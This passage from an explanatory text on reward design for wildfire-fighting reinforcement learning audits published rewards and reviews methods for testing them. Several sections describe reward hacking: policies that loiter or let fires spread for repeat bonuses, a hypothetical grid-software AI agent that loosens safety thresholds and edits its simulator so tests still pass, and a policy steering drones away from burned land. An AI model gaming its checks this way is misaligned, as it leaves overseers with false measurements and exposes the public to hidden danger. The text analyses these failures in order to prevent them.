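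This protection has two gaps. First, the reward can discourage fighting fires that crews will probably lose. Holding a fire on the map gives it more time to do damage that the reward counts, so fighting a fire with a 10% chance of containment raises the expected reward only if it adds less than 0.1 to the damage. Second, discounting during training shrinks the penalty for an escape at hour 24 to about 0.24 points, so a policy could score higher by delaying an escape than by accepting more than 0.24 points of early damage to prevent it. Burning the entire map subtracts 0.25 points through the area term, so this gap should matter only in extreme fires.

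### Auditing the HIVEX reward

The aerial firefighting task in *HIVEX* shows how hard it can be to tell which actions a published reward function rewards. The paper's main text gives the figure of 100 points for steering an aeroplane towards the water, discussed earlier as an oversized learning aid.

The appendix, however, lists 1 point for reaching the water. Its table of weights raises this to 100 only for a separate exercise in picking up water. The appendix is probably right about the main task, since it defines each term by a formula. If so, the reward for reaching the water is a tenth of the 10-point reward for the fire being out, not ten times as large.

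A second, more important ambiguity is whether the formulas apply each score once or at every step while its condition holds. They assign 1 point if the aeroplane is over the water, 10 points if no tree is burning, and −50 if any tree within 150 units of the village centre is burning.

| Condition | Total if the payment happens once | Total if it repeats for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane over the water | 1 | 500 |
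| No tree burning | 10 | 5,000 |
| Fire near the village | −50 | −25,000 |

If the reward for being over the water repeats at every step and the other two rewards don't repeat, an aeroplane that circled over the water for a 3,000-step episode would earn 3,000 points without fighting the fire. The reward depends only on the aeroplane's position, not on whether its tank needs filling.

If all three repeat, putting the fire out at step 1,000 instead of step 2,000 would earn an extra 10,000 points, a strong reward for speed. The same published numbers are therefore consistent with an incentive to loiter or to hurry. *HIVEX* is open source, so a designer who wants to use the task can read the code to find out which.

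The relative sizes of the rewards also cause problems, regardless of timing. An aeroplane earns up to 5 points for each burning tree it extinguishes and up to 1 point for each unburnt tree it wets. Wetting 11 trees can earn more than a single reward for ending the fire. If the village penalty applies only once, a fire that reaches the village but leaves 11 extra trees to extinguish could add 55 points to the return, 5 more than the penalty removes.

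The first goal of the task is to shorten the time the fire burns. The appendix defines a penalty of 0.01 points per step for this purpose, which would total 30 points over a full episode, but its weight is zero in the main task. That leaves a separate step penalty of at most 1 point per episode, which is the same for every policy if the episode continues after the fire is out. The reward for having no burning trees doesn't reliably encourage putting the fire out sooner either, because a policy also receives it when the island has burned down completely.

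None of this shows that the trained aeroplanes loiter or let the village burn. The main results give the total reward and the reward for extinguishing trees, both of which could rise with more fire. The appendix also reports how often fire came too close to the village, which is a more useful measure of how well the aeroplanes protected it.

### Paying again for the same fire

Crews who have knocked down a fire often stay to cool the hot spots, because embers can start it again. A reward of 10 points for each fire put out would discourage that work. Suppose an uncooled fire has a probability $q$ of reigniting each time, and crews always manage to put it out again. The average number of payments is

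$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

The policy collects an average of 20 points at $q = 0.5$ and 50 at $q = 0.8$. A policy that properly cools the embers collects 10.

*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this general form to study how a policy can cope when fires and firefighters come and go during an episode. Each firefighter has a fixed position on a small grid and chooses which fire to attack. Putting out a fire of size $s$ earns $2^s$ points, and a fire that burns out by itself loses $2^s$. The table gives average returns on a 4 by 4 grid over 100 steps.

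| | No new fires | Fires can spread | Fires start at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 12.0 | 19.5 | 228.8 |
| Doing nothing | −12 | −12 | −16 |

Within each column, doing nothing lost exactly the same number of points in every test, which suggests that each place can burn out only once. If so, the 229 points in the last column came mostly from repeatedly putting out fires in the same places, since letting every place burn out lost only 16 points.

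That isn't a fault in the reward when ignitions are random, because the firefighters can't affect where lightning strikes and more fires mean more useful work. The middle column is more worrying because they can affect how far a fire spreads. If the starting fires were the same in the first two columns, putting out each of them once would have scored 12 points. The trained policy scored 19.5, so an episode with more fire scored better than one in which every fire went out before it spread.

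The policy may have let fires spread and then collected the extra rewards, or the fires may have spread before anyone could reach them. The average reward per firefighting action fell from 1.09 without new fires to 0.41 with spreading fires, which is consistent with both explanations. Counting ignitions and burnt cells would help distinguish between them.

The exponent may add another incentive to wait. Putting out a fire of size 1 earns 2 points, while putting out a fire of size 3 earns 8. If $s$ rises while a fire is left alone, waiting can quadruple the reward, provided the firefighters can still put the fire out before it burns out.

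The drones in the previous section, trained only on an extinguishing bonus, had learned too little to exploit such bonuses, but a more capable policy might. A designer can remove the incentive by subtracting 10 points whenever a fire starts or restarts, to match the 10 points for putting it out. Each cycle of reigniting and extinguishing then yields zero net reward, or slightly less with discounting, because the penalty comes before the bonus. The alternative is to penalize burning itself, as FLARE and Firehose do.

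### Treating the written reward as evidence

The abandonment reward went wrong only in hard fires, so a designer who tested it only on easy ones could have missed the problem. This is a general weakness of adjusting a reward by trial and error, because the finished formula fits the situations the designer thought of and may fail in others.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a system should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Their method, *inverse reward design*, infers which rewards the designer could plausibly have meant, given the setting in which the designer chose the written one.

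In the paper's main example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on a map of grass and dirt paths. The robot is then used somewhere with lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If it simply maximises the reward as written, it may drive straight in. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test map, so the robot can't infer from her choice of reward how she feels about lava.

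The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ is the set the designer really meant, the model is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \phi(\tilde{w})}.$$

Here $\phi(\tilde{w})$ lists the average results of following the written reward in the training setting, such as the number of cells of each type that burn. The constant $\beta$ describes the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$.

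In an invented fire example, a designer tests two rewards on a map that contains a town and scrub. With reward A, the fire destroys 1 town cell and 6 scrub cells. With reward B, it destroys 3 town cells and 2 scrub cells. The designer chooses A.

| What the designer might really want | Cost of A's result | Cost of B's result | Probability of choosing A, with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town cell 5, scrub cell 1 | 11 | 17 | 99.8% |
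| Town cell 1, scrub cell 1 | 7 | 5 | 12% |

If both possibilities seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the designer values the town more rises from 50% to 89% after the choice of A.

Suppose the policy encounters a fuel depot, which the training map didn't have. The written reward assigns no penalty for burning it. But a designer who would have set that penalty at 0 and one who would have set it at 50 had equally good reasons to choose A, so the choice of A doesn't change the odds between 0 and 50. A cautious policy plans for 50 and keeps the fire away from the depot.

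The method would also help with the abandonment reward. In fires that need less than five hours of work, escape penalties of 5 and 50 lead to the same behaviour. If the designer tested only such fires, the method would treat both penalties as possible, and a cautious policy would keep fighting harder fires.

The calculation is computationally demanding because it compares the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires working out a new policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One uses a sample of possible rewards. The other treats the behaviour that the written reward produces as a set of demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

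They tested the idea on small grids with four types of terrain. In their examples, the robot avoided lava even though the training map had none. When one sensor indicated grass and another indicated the target, the robot went to a different target on which both sensors agreed. They report that the method did substantially better than following the written reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector, only raw terrain measurements.

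In these grids, the robot could drive around the lava, but in an emergency a fire keeps burning while a policy avoids unfamiliar options. If one plan endangers a depot and another endangers a reservoir, and the training map had neither, the policy can't choose between the plans just by avoiding what is unfamiliar.

The method also can't recover a goal that is missing from its inputs, so if nothing in the data measures risk to aircrews, none of the candidate rewards can include it. The candidates are still weighted sums, so none of them can represent a user who would choose the compromise plan C. The method assumes that the designer recognised good behaviour in the tests, which is doubtful when the designer is not the user. Its best use for a fire service may be to list the weights that the tests didn't determine, so that the designer can ask the user about them before training.

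### Whether outcome-based rewards lead to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that repairing rewards will fail for sufficiently capable systems, because there are too many possible faults to find and exclude in advance. They accept that designers can usually repair a reward once they have seen it fail, and that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless.

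In one example, an electricity company uses an AI agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and for keeping the software able to pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes increase both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would be unlikely to achieve this, because the harm depends on skill.

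The theory covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes but not the actions that led to them. For example, it covers a reward based on final burnt area but not a reward for imitating an experienced incident commander, which scores actions.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result that a policy could achieve if it were chosen without any information about the environment or the user's wishes. They illustrate it with an untrained robot, which falls over and achieves nothing, good or bad. The lower baseline is the result of expertly pursuing a reward unrelated to the user's wishes. They expect this to be much worse, since a very capable agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

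Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the user's wishes that a reward must contain to keep the average result above the threshold:

$$I \ge \frac{d}{p}.$$

The quantity $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The quantity $d$ grows as the lower baseline approaches zero, and it typically reflects how many bits it takes to identify one safe outcome. The reward also has to identify roughly $1/p$ fallbacks, because that outcome may turn out to be unreachable.

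How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline, with the theorem's allowance for variation, is 0.01, then $d$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is far more than a hand-written formula contains, but small for a modern collection of human judgements.

Marklund and colleagues suppose that a single outcome, which for a coding agent is a long record of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to describe. They also suppose that the reward would need millions or billions of fallbacks, which brings the total to millions or billions of terabytes. These figures are illustrative, and the paper has no experiments.

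The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is false for a fire, since anyone who minds losing 100 houses also minds losing 99. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group is equally good. It argues that grouping hardly reduces the information required, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. It analyses the extreme case, in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

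That step is the weakest part of the argument, at least for emergencies. No commander can choose exactly which trees burn, so any one pattern of burnt trees is almost unattainable. But the group of outcomes in which the town survives and less than 2 square km burns may be attainable in most fires. If the chance of reaching such a group is 80%, the minimum in the example falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3 bits. A low minimum removes this reason for thinking a reward can't be safe, though it doesn't prove that the reward is safe.

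The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and chooses the best possible policy for its reward. The wildfire policies described here are far less capable, and they would normally stop learning before deployment. Marklund and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped learning isn't explicitly pursuing its objective during use, and they leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

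Their third theorem is more encouraging, showing that however little information a reward contains, some reward with that much information will beat the higher baseline if the designer limits how hard the system pursues it. The theorem doesn't identify the right limit. In practice, designers limit pursuit by keeping the policy close to a trusted one or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt among earlier discussions of limiting capability. They also suggest updating the reward as the user watches the system act, but their theorems cover only fixed rewards.

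The Palisades policy already has a strict limit of this kind, because it can only choose among 17 tactics. It can let a fire escape, but it can't rewrite the simulator or switch off a sensor. A policy could affect its own measurements if a fire service let it direct the drones that measure how much protected land has burned. If it were trained on the losses the drones report rather than actual losses, it could improve its score by sending the drones away from burned land.

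## Testing a reward and its policy before use

Training takes a lot of time and computation, so the quickest checks come before it. A designer can score a few sample incidents by hand and find out in an afternoon whether the reward ranks them as the user would. Testing the trained policy takes longer but is still necessary, because a policy can fail even when the reward is right.

### Incidents that everyone ranks the same way

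The first check uses pairs of incidents where nobody would dispute which is better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied it to published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher score.

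Suppose a reward gives a car 1 point per km and subtracts 3 points for a crash. On a 10 km trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 2 points and a parked car scores 0. A designer who looks only at completed trips, which score 10, would not notice that the reward ranks crashing above staying parked.

For a fire, the designer can compare the score of a plan with the score for leaving the aircraft on the ground. The reward in the previous section that favoured letting a hard fire escape fails this check. The designer can also compare two fires that are identical except that an aircrew is injured in one. If they get the same score, the reward has no term for aircrew safety.

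### How much risk the reward accepts

Many real choices are between a safe option and a gamble. Knox and colleagues test these with an *indifference point*, the chance of success at which the reward scores the two equally. If the safe option has a return of $G_{\text{safe}}$, the indifference point is the probability $p$ that satisfies

$$G_{\text{safe}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{failure}}.$$

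For driving, the safe option is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues converted each $p$ into the number of km per collision at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. They exempt one of the nine from real-world standards because it was written for a racing game.

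In an invented fire, crews can hold a line that will certainly lose 2 square km of protected zone. They can also burn off the vegetation ahead of the fire, which saves the whole zone if it works and loses 8 square km if it fails. Both options take the same time. If the reward charges $w$ points per square km, the indifference point satisfies

$$-2w = -8w(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 75\%.$$

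The weight $w$ cancels out, so if a fire chief would want a 95% chance of success before trying the burn, no value of $w$ can set that threshold. Squaring the loss raises the indifference point to about 94%, so in this case the designer needs to change the formula.

Severe penalties can keep a policy from improving during training. If the penalty for a crash is large, a policy that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying parked is its best option, and then never get better at driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

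They also suggest expressing every goal in money, which makes the exchange rates between goals easy to compare with published figures. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. The Palisades score implied a value of €0.64 million, well under a tenth of that. Using money helps less with smoke or habitat, where people disagree about the price.

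### Eight checks and what they found

Knox and colleagues list eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning. They reviewed 19 driving papers and examined ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers who wrote them.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to act, added without a safeguard such as the potential-based form | 13 of 19 used shaping; of the 8 examined closely, none discussed a safeguard |
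| Order of preference | A worse incident that scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | An indifference point the user would reject | 9 of 9, including the racing game |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing goal | An outcome that matters but has no term | Not counted |
| Redundant goals | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
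| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the policy looked good | 8 of the 8 whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or end of episode | 9 of 10 |

The survey is several years old and covers driving, so its percentages don't apply to firefighting, but the faults it describes also appear in firefighting rewards. *HIVEX* is unclear about when rewards are given, so it would fail the last check. The Palisades score has overlapping terms, so it would fail the check for redundant goals.

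Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design partly because it fits the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of conditions. They accept it for tuning a shaping reward, which is only a learning aid. They also accept changing the reward after watching a policy, if the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires. They would therefore allow a designer to add a campsite that everyone had forgotten, but not to double the weight on houses because one algorithm learned slowly.

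### Measuring agreement with the user

Once the obvious pairs are in order, the designer can ask the user to rank a more varied set of incidents. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. The coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}},$$

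where $P$ is the number of pairs that the user and the reward put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs tied only for the user. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

The earlier plans F, C and P take 6, 8 and 10 hours and lose 3, 2 and 0.5 square km, respectively. A fourth plan, D, takes 11 hours and loses 3 square km. If the user ranks the four plans C, P, F, D, the ranking orders six pairs.

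| Penalty for $T$ hours and $L$ square km | Ranking by the reward | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T + L$ | F, C, P, D | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| $T + 2.5L$ | P, C, F, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $T + 0.5L^2$ | C, P, F, D | 6 | 0 | 1 |

No weighted sum gives a coefficient above 0.67 here, because none ranks C first. If the coefficient stops rising after a designer has tried many weights, the form of the reward is a likely cause.

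The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it can hide how serious a disagreement is. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with four options: a successful trip, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Their sample reward scores these 10, 0, −50 and 4, so it ranks the gamble above staying parked. Most people would reverse that order. With one pair wrong out of six, the coefficient is again 0.67, the same as for the mild disagreement about plans C and P. The designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the coefficient.

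Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, as long as the incidents in each pair have the same starting conditions. For a fire service, that means ranking different responses to the same fire. Muslimani and colleagues found that, in their small test task, coefficients from 12 attempts closely tracked those from 1,200. A wildfire response can go wrong in many more ways, so 12 may be too few. The researchers advise including very different kinds of behaviour, because a flaw that affects only one kind won't show up if the sample leaves out that kind.

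### Two small studies of the coefficient

In the 2025 study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between ready-made rewards for a grid task about finding food and water. Booth and colleagues had earlier seen practitioners struggle to write rewards for the same task. Each participant worked under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings added.

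When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. They did so 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the chart as well. They also reported less mental effort. They finished sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the recorded times did not include ranking the attempts.

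That ranking made the coefficient look better than it is. Participants believed the ranking came from a domain expert, but Muslimani and colleagues generated it from the task's performance measure, which they also used to decide which reward was better. A real fire chief's ranking would contain mistakes and might reflect goals that the reward has no term for.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave to both clips in a pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

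Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. The control group had five participants and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

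Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The 2026 paper therefore also has a program learn the weights. It replaces each pair's verdict of right or wrong with a smooth curve,

$$y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the clips' returns, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The program looks for the reward with the highest average. Because the curve flattens out, an answer that the reward gets badly wrong has little pull on the weights, which helps if the answer was a slip. It is less helpful if the answer was the only one about a rare disaster.

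With the learned rewards, the lander reached the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% with the usual Bradley-Terry fit, though that gap could be due to chance. With its standard hand-written reward, it succeeded every time.

High agreement on recorded incidents doesn't guarantee a good policy either, as the experiment by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues showed.

### Results to report after training

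For each policy, the user needs separate figures for hours to containment, protected land lost, injuries and every other goal. The report should give these as averages and for the worst 5% of fires. The designer also needs the return. Among the papers Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and only three of those reported the return. Without it, a reader can't tell whether frequent crashes came from a bad reward or from training that failed to maximise a good one.

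To find out which weights to discuss again with the user, the designer can halve and double each one, retrain, and compare the separate figures. If hours and land barely change, a rough weight is good enough. If the policy switches from something like plan F to something like plan P, the designer should show the user both outcomes and ask which they want. This takes a lot of computing, since four weights with five training runs per setting already require 40 runs.

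### A comparison rule that could not see the fire

A trained policy also needs to be tested against a strong alternative. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* compares a trained helicopter policy with a rule. Under the policy, 1,529 cells burned, compared with 4,931 under the rule. The policy also finished in 410 steps instead of 883 and used 14,400 gallons of water instead of 37,600.

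But the rule dropped its water without observing the fire, while the policy received maps of the burning cells and a signal when the helicopter was above one. Much of the policy's advantage could therefore come from knowing where the fire was. A simple rule that flies to the nearest burning cell and drops water could use the same information. The paper gives one pair of results with no measure of variability, so it is also unclear how much the figures would vary from fire to fire.

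Firehose and the Stanford drone project showed that rules of that kind are hard to beat. A policy that performs worse than such a rule isn't ready for use, even if it performs much better than random actions.

The fixed rule in the Palisades experiment was also weak, containing slightly fewer fires than random tactics did. Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it is a single static rule, not a validated model of expert practice, and that a rule that adapts to the fire might do better. A fire service could ask an experienced air-attack officer to write an adaptive rule, give that rule the same information as the policy, and run both on the same simulated fires.

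### One reward, three regions

The same researchers ran the most complete test of changed conditions. They trained one policy on the Palisades scenario, one on the Pyrenees and one on both, with 150,000 simulated fires each. The fleet, the tactics and the form of the reward stayed the same. They then tested every policy on the same 1,000 new fires in each region and another 1,000 on the island of Salamis, where none of the policies had trained. The table gives the mean mission scores, where 1 is best and a negative score means the fire escaped.

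| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The policy trained in Palisades did hardly better than random tactics in the Pyrenees and had the lowest score of all on Salamis. The Pyrenees policy transferred much better to other areas, containing 95.5% of the Palisades fires, compared with 98.1% for the policy trained there. Çetinkaya and colleagues at one point call this gap insignificant, but it is significant, though small, in their own paired test.

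Training on both regions did not measurably reduce performance in either one. Averaged over the two, the combined policy outperformed the Pyrenees policy by only 0.015, and nearly all of that difference came from Palisades.

Their explanation is that fires in Palisades are too easy to contain. Random tactics already contain 88% of them, so better choices seldom earn more reward during training there. The Pyrenees has more fires whose outcome depends on the tactics. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three regions and one trained policy of each kind.

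The three numbers in the state that identify the region may also have contributed. A policy trained only on Palisades never received the values for the other two regions, so its response to them was untrained. The Pyrenees policy had likewise never received the Palisades values but still performed adequately there, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The order of training also mattered. A policy trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires averaged 0.467 over the two regions. Mixing the regions throughout training gave 0.495, and training on the Pyrenees alone gave 0.480. The researchers suggest that the policy partly forgot the first region while learning the second.

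A reward formula can stay fixed and still produce a useless policy when conditions change. The Pyrenees policy did better in the Pyrenees than the Palisades policy did, with the same aircraft and the same form of reward, so the Palisades policy had failed to learn better tactics that were available there. Changing the reward's weights would have been the wrong fix. The exchange rates in the reward differed between regions, but the escape penalty, which dominates the score, was the same everywhere. A reward without such a dominant term would need its exchange rates checked again in each region.

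Smaller changes also lowered scores. A Pyrenees policy trained on fires from a single starting point scored 0.927 with that starting point and −0.069 when it varied. In hotter, drier weather with 20% more wind, the combined policy's score in Palisades dropped from 0.973 to 0.380, though its lead over the better of the two comparison rules grew from 0.113 to 0.232. In mild weather, every policy in Palisades, including random tactics, scored at least 0.995.

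Fires of moderate difficulty separate good policies from bad ones, because the choice of policy seems not to matter in mild weather and nearly every policy fails in the harshest Pyrenees weather. Tests at the extremes are still useful for finding out where the fleet itself is too small.

### Watching what the policy does

A policy can score well on varied fires even when it behaves in ways nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers programs that automate trial and error by having a language model revise its own reward code after each round of training. Some of these programs also include a check that takes little compute. CARD, for example, keeps records of earlier attempts and, before training on a new reward, tests whether it ranks the successful attempts above the failures.

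The researchers compared six published methods on simulated robots and tested 30 design choices. Only four choices clearly helped, all of them simple:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored best during training instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- judging rewards by success at the task
- giving the language model four turns of history.

Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

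Nine of 67 learned policies for humanoid robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers watched the robots and judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked on the spot, earned about as much. In a care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

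The ratings are preliminary, since both raters worked on the paper, but few people would dispute them. The raters' judgements from video of whether the robot had completed the task correlated strongly with the benchmark for simple manipulation (0.78), but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26). Video does not show force. A recording of a simulated fire would also not show smoke exposure or how close an aircraft came to its safety limits, so the user needs those measurements alongside the video.

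It is safer to decide in advance how to select the fires the user watches, because a designer who picks the clips will be tempted to show the best ones. The selection could include five typical fires, the five with the greatest losses and five in which two candidate policies gave very different orders. By watching whole episodes, Reymond and colleagues caught the epidemic policies that reopened too early.

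Some objections concern fairness more than damage. *SEED-SET* (2026) is a method for testing systems against stakeholders' ethical criteria. A fire service could apply the same idea by showing representatives of two districts how each policy divides the aircraft between the districts and asking which divisions they would accept. It could then simulate more fires like the ones they disagreed about. The representatives might reject the policy with the lowest total losses because the same district always bears them.

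If the policy will advise a commander instead of giving orders, its explanations need testing too. *ADESSE* (2024) is a method for explaining an AI adviser's recommendations to the person who has to decide. An explanation can help a commander notice that the policy has ignored a road closure, but a fluent one could make bad advice more convincing. A trial can measure both effects by mixing deliberately bad recommendations with the policy's real ones and counting how many of each the commanders accept, with and without the explanations.
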